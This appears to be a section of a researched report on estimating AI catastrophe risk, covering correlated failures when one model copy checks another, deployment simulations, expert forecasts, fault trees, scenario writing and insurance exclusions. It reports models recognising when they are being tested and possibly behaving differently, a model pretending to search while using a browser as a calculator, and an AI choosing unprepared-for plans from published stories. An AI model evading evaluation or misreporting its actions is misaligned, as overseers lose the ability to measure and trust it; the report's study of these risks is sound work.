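Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one task about the position of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. On the other three versions combined, the models gave only 11 wrong answers out of 324.

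### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model have even more in common, since they are the same program with the same training. A query that defeats one copy will probably defeat the rest. This is the problem of correlated defaults again, and the formula for two bonds applies. Suppose a company uses one copy to check another's work, and each misses 1% of dangerous errors. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss an error once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance is

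0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0021,

or about once in 480. The second copy still helps, but about twenty times less than the company might think.

Correlation also changes what a failure rate means. A model that fails independently once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times every day if it is used a billion times a day. The same average rate could come from a model that works perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000 but fails in 0.1% of uses on the remaining day, because of something that affects all the copies, such as a faulty update to a program they rely on. That would be a million failures in one day. A hospital system or payment network that could absorb 1,000 scattered errors might not survive a million at once. Three million successful trials on an ordinary day would not have revealed this risk, because they all took place on the same day and so count as a single trial of whether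 such a failure occurs.

### When use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, but small differences in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

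Building tests from real conversations can make them more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last answer from each, and had a new, unreleased model write another. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then counted again in real use after the release.

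Few AI safety tests have been checked so directly against what happened later. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, but they did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by half or more. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

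People also change how they use a model. Rates of misbehaviour usually varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million simulated ones.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, every method in this section will underestimate the danger, and more tests of the same kind will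 only make testers more confident in the wrong figure.

### Events without repeated trials

The methods above estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of answer or action, but not how much harm follows. The harm from a dangerous answer depends partly on whether the person who receives it can use it, and sampling more answers from the model won't show that.

For the disasters that worry experts most, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system, there may be no series of trials. Suppose companies have released 20 powerful models without a catastrophe. If each release is an independent trial with the same probability p of catastrophe, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives about 14% per release. Even that weak limit applies to the next model only if it is like the previous 20, but companies build each new model to do things that earlier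 ones could not. In Knight's terms, there is no group of similar instances from which to calculate a rate, so any probability for such an event has to come largely from judgement.

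## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. The superforecasters had shown their accuracy mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within two years.

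### The tournament of 2022

Participants made forecasts alone and then revised them over several stages of discussion in teams. In 2022 the organisers could not yet tell whose forecasts about 2100 were right, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more for predicting this well. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments.

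Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts on AI. Catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
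| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 and a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. These figures are dated, since forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because no result would arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated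 how worried everyone else was.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants gave more mundane explanations: slow written threads, replies that took more than a week, and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Other commenters pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median forecasts therefore come from an unusual group of specialists.

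Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, does not settle which group to believe either. The top fifth of scorers gave lower risks, with a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. But only five experts were in that top fifth, and superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

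In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were worried about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a median probability of 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP began with 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant if progress is slow,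 and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are conditional, so they don't estimate how likely rapid progress is. The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Even the 10% forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because LEAP has a different and broader membership.

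The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster was more pessimistic on this question, at 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies a chance of about 15% by that year for the experts.

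*Prioritizing risks from AI* is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The financial threshold is only about three times what the attacks of 11 September cost insurers.

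Nor can anyone simply add the 18 risks together. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

If all 18 described the same few events, the total could be little more than 10%. LEAP's estimate of about 15% is near the bottom of that range, although it includes events with far fewer deaths. The most likely explanation is that the Delphi experts judged each risk separately, counted intangible harms, and never considered what their answers implied together.

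### What happened to the forecasts of AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
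|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surge in the ability of language models produced all four outcomes, so they were far from independent. If they had been independent, all four together would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The evidence in favour of the experts is probably closer to what a single question provides, a factor of two to four.

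The forecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat assuming that the trend would continue either.

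The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This success is a weak reason to use them to forecast catastrophes, since a rule that always predicts no disaster will be right until the first disaster occurs.

Later forecasts of mathematics are harder to mark. In August and September 2025, LEAP's members estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd gave a 38% chance around November 2025 that AI would solve the next one, in answer to a question posed by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

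In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, which is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was also made with AI that month. The question about 2027 will still almost certainly resolve "no", because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, and that takes at least two years from publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gives this reason in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* for his forecasts of 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. He will get a better score for 2027 than the experts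 who said 10%, because he read the rules more carefully.

Forecasters were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in 2026. In a survey that began on 20 April, LEAP's members predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

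### From errors about capability to errors about harm

People who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its danger, but the one error does not imply the other. A forecast of catastrophe has two main parts:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

Benchmarks and mathematical proofs are evidence about the first factor. The second is a conditional forecast, like estimates of how mortgage losses would respond to a fall in house prices. Analysts could base those estimates on data from thousands of loans, but nobody has data on how often a very powerful AI causes a catastrophe.

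A survey after the tournament makes it possible to roughly separate the two factors. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that either can fully substitute for human labour or transforms the world to a comparable degree. Hadshar reports the respondents' answers.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
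|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about progress | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' estimate rises more than fourfold when they assume AGI, so if they are wrong about AI progress, their original figure could be several times too low. But the same assumption only narrows the gap between the groups from a factor of nine to a factor of six. They disagreed mainly about what AGI would do. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. The other side replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is almost no evidence for either position.

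The speed of progress may still affect the second factor, because faster progress gives society less time to adapt. LEAP's members gave that reason for expecting more danger from rapid progress. Arrival in 2030 could then be riskier than arrival in 2069, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them because "by 2070" covers both dates.

The most accurate forecasters don't agree about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to raise their estimates, but not to adopt the experts' figures.

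### Why scoring cannot settle small probabilities

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. After n questions without a disaster, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of (0.999/0.99)^n. A factor of 20 requires

(0.999/0.99)^n = 20, which gives n ≈ 331.

A single disaster would favour the 1% forecaster by a factor of ten, and it would take another 254 questions without a disaster to cancel that out. If the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 28% chance of at least one disaster in the first 331 questions. A reliable comparison therefore needs several hundred independent questions, all about rare events. The whole tournament had 172 questions, many about ordinary matters such as the price of hydrogen.

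The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments often use, makes the difference hard to see. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If 1% is the correct probability, a forecaster who says 0.1% will on average score worse by only 0.009², or about 0.00008, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalises a forecaster who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened. This penalty is more appropriate for such errors, but logarithmic scoring cannot reduce the number of questions needed below 331, because that calculation already uses all the information in the outcomes.

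Only one history is available for testing forecasts of a global catastrophe. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the AI experts' 12% by a factor of only 0.979/0.88, or 1.11. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then be 53% confident in the lower one.

Short-term questions were meant to get around this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The tournament's results so far support this warning. Forecasters who do well on short-term questions might still turn out to do well on questions about 2030, which would be a modest reason to trust their forecasts further ahead.

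### How the question changes the answer

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates outside the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed the same sample some example odds, such as a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming American president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

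The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which one changed the answers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed showing the same examples as percentages, which would separate the two effects. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament itself, because the experts had already thought about the questions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates by a factor of 600.

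Percentages probably push small estimates upwards. People tend to overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1, according to research reviewed in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. One cause is that the scale stops at 0, so if the right answer is 0.1%, a careless guess can be far too high but at most 0.1 percentage points too low. Odds, however, can mislead readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some people take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number.

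Sometimes a survey asks experts to predict their panel's judgment instead of giving a probability. To find out how fast AI would progress, LEAP asked members what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers may not be probabilities. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 30%, even if they are also sure that most of the panel will choanother. The institute agreed to correct a related point, that it had reported the figures as the chance of each scenario without explaining that they concerned which scenario would best match reality.

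The method of combining forecasts also affects the result. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 30%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 3%. The median does not reflect the one forecast of serious danger, and anyone who thinks all ten forecasters are equally likely to be right should use the average. But an average depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts have very fat tails, so averaging more forecasts may not bring the result closer to a stable value. This is less of a problem for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, than for forecasts of deaths or costs.

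### Whether such estimates should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these figures. They say a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar cases, such as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, such as physicists have for the paths of asteroids. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and putting a number on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

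The survey of graduates strongly supports their view, because the same sample of people produced both a 2% chance of extinction and a chance of 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. A government that weighed costs against benefits would treat the first as an emergency and could ignore the second.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities for rare and unique events, including in policy. Hickman worked on the tournament and was employed by Metaculus when she wrote the reply. The strongest argument on her side is that declining to estimate a risk also implies a judgement about it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments must set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions, which makes sense only if an invasion is very unlikely. Their essay also contends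 that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk, which is a forecast about something that has never happened.

Tetlock and colleagues, who made the same point against Taleb, add that demagogues can more easily dominate a debate when nobody states probabilities. When someone states a number, others can at least ask what it is based on.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. This works well for measures that have few drawbacks and bring other benefits. It doesn't help in deciding whether to take a measure with large drawbacks, such as halting AI development, which is justified only if the danger is large enough.

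Some decisions also need more precision than others. When the tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the experts still gave AI the most, but the superforecasters gave more to nuclear weapons than to AI.

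## Scenario models and insurance for an AI catastrophe

An expert who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to judge a long chain of events all at once. Nuclear engineers also have very few disasters to learn from, but they break the path to an accident into steps and estimate each one separately, and some of those steps happen often enough to measure. Researchers are now trying to apply this method to AI. Insurers, who would lose money if the estimates were wrong, have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

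### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND gates, where all of them have to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. The American nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

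In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, manage its customer records. The disaster is the permanent loss of those records, which happens only if the agent issues a command to delete them, a program that reviews its commands lets it through, and the backups are unusable. The agent might issue the command because it misunderstands an instruction (a 4% chance each year) or because an attacker tricks it (1%). The review program misses 10% of such commands, and the backups fail 5% of the time.

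OR gate: 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0496

AND gate: 0.0496 × 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00025

The company should therefore expect to lose its records about once in 4,000 years. It can also use the tree to decide what to fix. Halving the failure rate of the backups would halve the risk, while stopping every attacker would reduce it by only about a fifth.

The event tree uses the same figures but starts from the deletion command, so it includes the milder outcomes too.

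| After the command | Probability | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review program stops it | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| The review fails but the backups work | 9.5% | $1 million | $95,000 |
| Both fail | 0.5% | $100 million | $500,000 |

The expected loss is $595,000 per command, or about $30,000 a year. The rarest outcome contributes 84% of it.

### When safeguards fail together

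These figures assume that the two safeguards fail independently. But the agent may also be able to delete the backups, so a command that gets past the review program often destroys them too. If the backups fail in half of the cases where the review fails, and never otherwise, each safeguard has the same failure rate as before, but both fail together after 5% of commands instead of 0.5%. The company should then expect to lose its records once in 400 years. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this weakness, which pooled mortgages also had.

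Independence matters much less at an OR gate. The yearly chance of the deletion command stays between 4% and 5%, however much its two causes overlap.

The error at an AND gate grows with the number of safeguards. Five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 100,000 cases. If a single flaw disables all five in 1% of cases, the true figure is at least 1 in 100, and a sixth safeguard with the same flaw would not help. In March 1975, a few months before the final Reactor Safety Study appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled several safety systems at once.

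### What AI risk models lack

A usable risk model needs a scenario, which traces the path from a source of danger to the harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published work on AI usually treats the two separately. Developers mostly measure capabilities, such as how well a model does on hacking tests. A test score is only an input to a risk model, because the damage also depends on how many criminals use the AI model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Published scenarios tend to cover one field each and often stop before they reach the harm. As a result, researchers often put numbers on the steps that are easiest to measure, which may not be the ones that matter most.

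The non-profit SaferAI, where most of Touzet and colleagues work, has tried to connect the two for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe its method, which estimates how AI changes four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and the damage a successful attack does. In a simplified version, the expected damage is the product of all four, so if AI doubled each, the expected damage would grow sixteenfold.

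The four factors are unlikely to be independent, since the same AI model affects them all. If each has a separate 50% chance of doubling, the expected damage is multiplied by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. If there is a 50% chance that all four double together and otherwise none do, it is multiplied by (1 + 16)/2, or 8.5. Assuming independence in that case would make the forecast about 40% too low, even if every individual estimate were correct.

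Most current AI risk models assume that the quantities in them are independent. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, call this assumption "rarely justified", because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work, because someone would have to estimate the correlation between every pair of quantities. Five quantities have ten pairs, and ten have 45. Several participants therefore doubted that more detailed risk models were worth building while the data remain so poor.

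The workshop also concluded that many estimates may be lower bounds, because analysts model only a few scenarios. A lower bound can still help a government compare precautions, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a legal limit. Some estimates may not even be lower bounds, because analysts may overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include.

Most of the models are also static. They describe one method of attack against one set of defences, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other, sometimes within a single attack.

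Checking the results is harder still, since there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, a trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a task, and analysts can compare the result with experts' earlier estimates for that step. Such tests are worthwhile, but they don't check how the steps depend on each other.

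Another suggestion is to build several models and see whether they agree. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank the same precaution first, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Agreement means less if the models rely on the same experts, which is likely because few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of experts, but then the estimates come from the kind of system whose danger they are supposed to measure.

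Some of the gaps are institutional. Participants thought an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it. They also wanted safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that honestly report a danger before they have fixed it. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials from President Trump's AI task force made a similar recommendation in November 2026.

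### "Dark Speculation"

A fault tree needs a disaster at the top, so somebody has to think of one first. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose making this a regular job and dividing it among three groups:

1. Writers compose detailed stories about AI catastrophes.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often each kind of event would happen and what it would cost.
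3. Decision-makers combine these estimates with those for disasters that have already happened, publish the result and order the next story.

The American government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the Treasury asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. But it didn't ask how often such an attack would happen, so the exercise is no precedent for estimating frequency, which is the harder half of the proposal.

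To combine the stories, the decision-makers multiply each one's frequency by its average loss and add up the results:

expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

Here λ is the number of events expected per year and ξ is the average loss per event. The table shows the result for three hypothetical scenarios.

| Story | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes a popular AI agent corrupt thousands of companies' records | Once in 5 years | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
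| Criminals use AI to black out several American states | Once in 50 years | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | Once in 1,000 years | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Total | | | $11.4 billion |

The pandemic makes up 88% of the total, although only about one in 220 of the events would be a pandemic. If underwriters assume one every 10,000 years, the total falls to $2.4 billion. If they assume one every 100 years, it rises to $101.4 billion. Doubling the frequency of the faulty updates would add just $0.4 billion. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the pandemic's frequency, for which underwriters have the least evidence. The total would also match the losses in hardly any real year, since none of the three events would happen in about 80% of years.

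Each scenario's frequency has to be multiplied by its own loss before the results are added. Multiplying the sum of the three frequencies by the plain average of the three losses gives about $740 billion a year, 65 times too much, because the average treats the pandemic as if it were as common as the faulty updates. The paper's notation makes this mistake easy, since it writes the estimate for several scenarios as one frequency times one average loss.

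### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the writers, because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. An underwriter who did not write the story can more easily give the event a frequency close to zero. This independence protects against exaggeration as well as complacency, but only if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues concede that anxious underwriters might inflate their estimate and lead a regulator to ban a technology because of it.

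The proposal does not really solve a problem with detailed scenarios. Underwriters need details such as the street corner and the wind direction to estimate the damage from a bomb, but each detail makes the scenario less likely. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner on a particular day is practically zero. Decision-makers need the frequency of a whole class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how broad that class is. If two scenarios belong to overlapping classes, the total includes some attacks twice.

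The stories may be more useful for finding places to intervene. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Two possible interventions are monitoring AI systems for suspicious requests and watching laboratories for missing supplies. Both could be good ideas even if the attack's estimated frequency is wrong by a factor of 100.

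### Stories that nobody writes

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second. But scenarios cannot be used to estimate the events that remain in the third group, so a total risk estimate based on scenarios always leaves those events out.

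The paper includes a proof that analysts who skip the exercise will underestimate the risk. If they notice each imagined danger with probability π, they miss a share 1 − π of the expected loss. With π at 60%, they would miss about $4.6 billion of the $11.4 billion in the table. But the proof compares their estimate with the exercise's own estimate, not the true risk, and it assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. It shows that omitting dangers lowers the estimate, but it doesn't establish that the exercise's estimate is close to correct.

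Scenario writers will also tend to imagine some kinds of disaster more than others. They may favor events that are dramatic, resemble past ones, or fall in fields they know well. Mixed teams would help, but no team can check a list for disasters that nobody has thought of. The paper acknowledges that a long list may even make people too confident that little is missing.

Its mathematics also assumes that catastrophes arrive at random and at a steady rate. But one newly discovered software flaw can set off a series of attacks, and damage to the power grid can spread to banks and transport. Publishing the stories could give terrorists ideas, and an AI system with harmful aims might read them and choose a plan that people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

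Even a model that includes the right scenario can underestimate how often it will happen. An underwriter who misjudged bin Laden's motives, as the aviation analysts did in 1999, would have assigned a low frequency to a suicide hijacking.

### Why insurers exclude AI losses

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never considered when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent AI". American insurers were in the same position with terrorism before September 2001.

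Some insurers have started to remove the ambiguity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

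Insurers' two main reasons are that they have few past claims from which to calculate a premium and that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses.

An example illustrates the second reason. An insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it should expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 130, so it needs little more than $130 million to be safe. If all the companies use the same AI model and their claims come together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it would go bankrupt even if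 it had correctly based its premiums on the average.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Gregory Allen (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four policy interventions to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance, which he thinks could speed up adoption. That is plausible for insurance against everyday mistakes, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund. A market for such claims could do well even if no insurer covered a catastrophe.

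### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, it warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

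The statement about capacity is almost certainly true. American property and casualty insurers have roughly $1 trillion of capital in total. They could pay for the hypothetical blackout, but paying for even a tenth of the hypothetical pandemic would use up all their capital, whether or not AI caused it. The warning is about how large the loss would be if a catastrophe happened, and it includes no estimate of how likely one is.

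*Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal". The warning is weak evidence of how probable a catastrophe is. Shareholders can sue a company that failed to mention a danger, so lawyers have good reason to list even remote ones.

A more ordinary disclosure is better evidence of how little insurance covers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurers did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without limit. Its insurance can therefore run out long before what most people would call a catastrophe.

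### What the exclusions are evidence of

One reading of the exclusions is that insurers, who lose money when they are wrong, see a very large tail risk in AI. Their concern about thousands of simultaneous claims supports this. Because a policy usually has a maximum payout, it would take many customers' disasters at once to ruin a large insurer.

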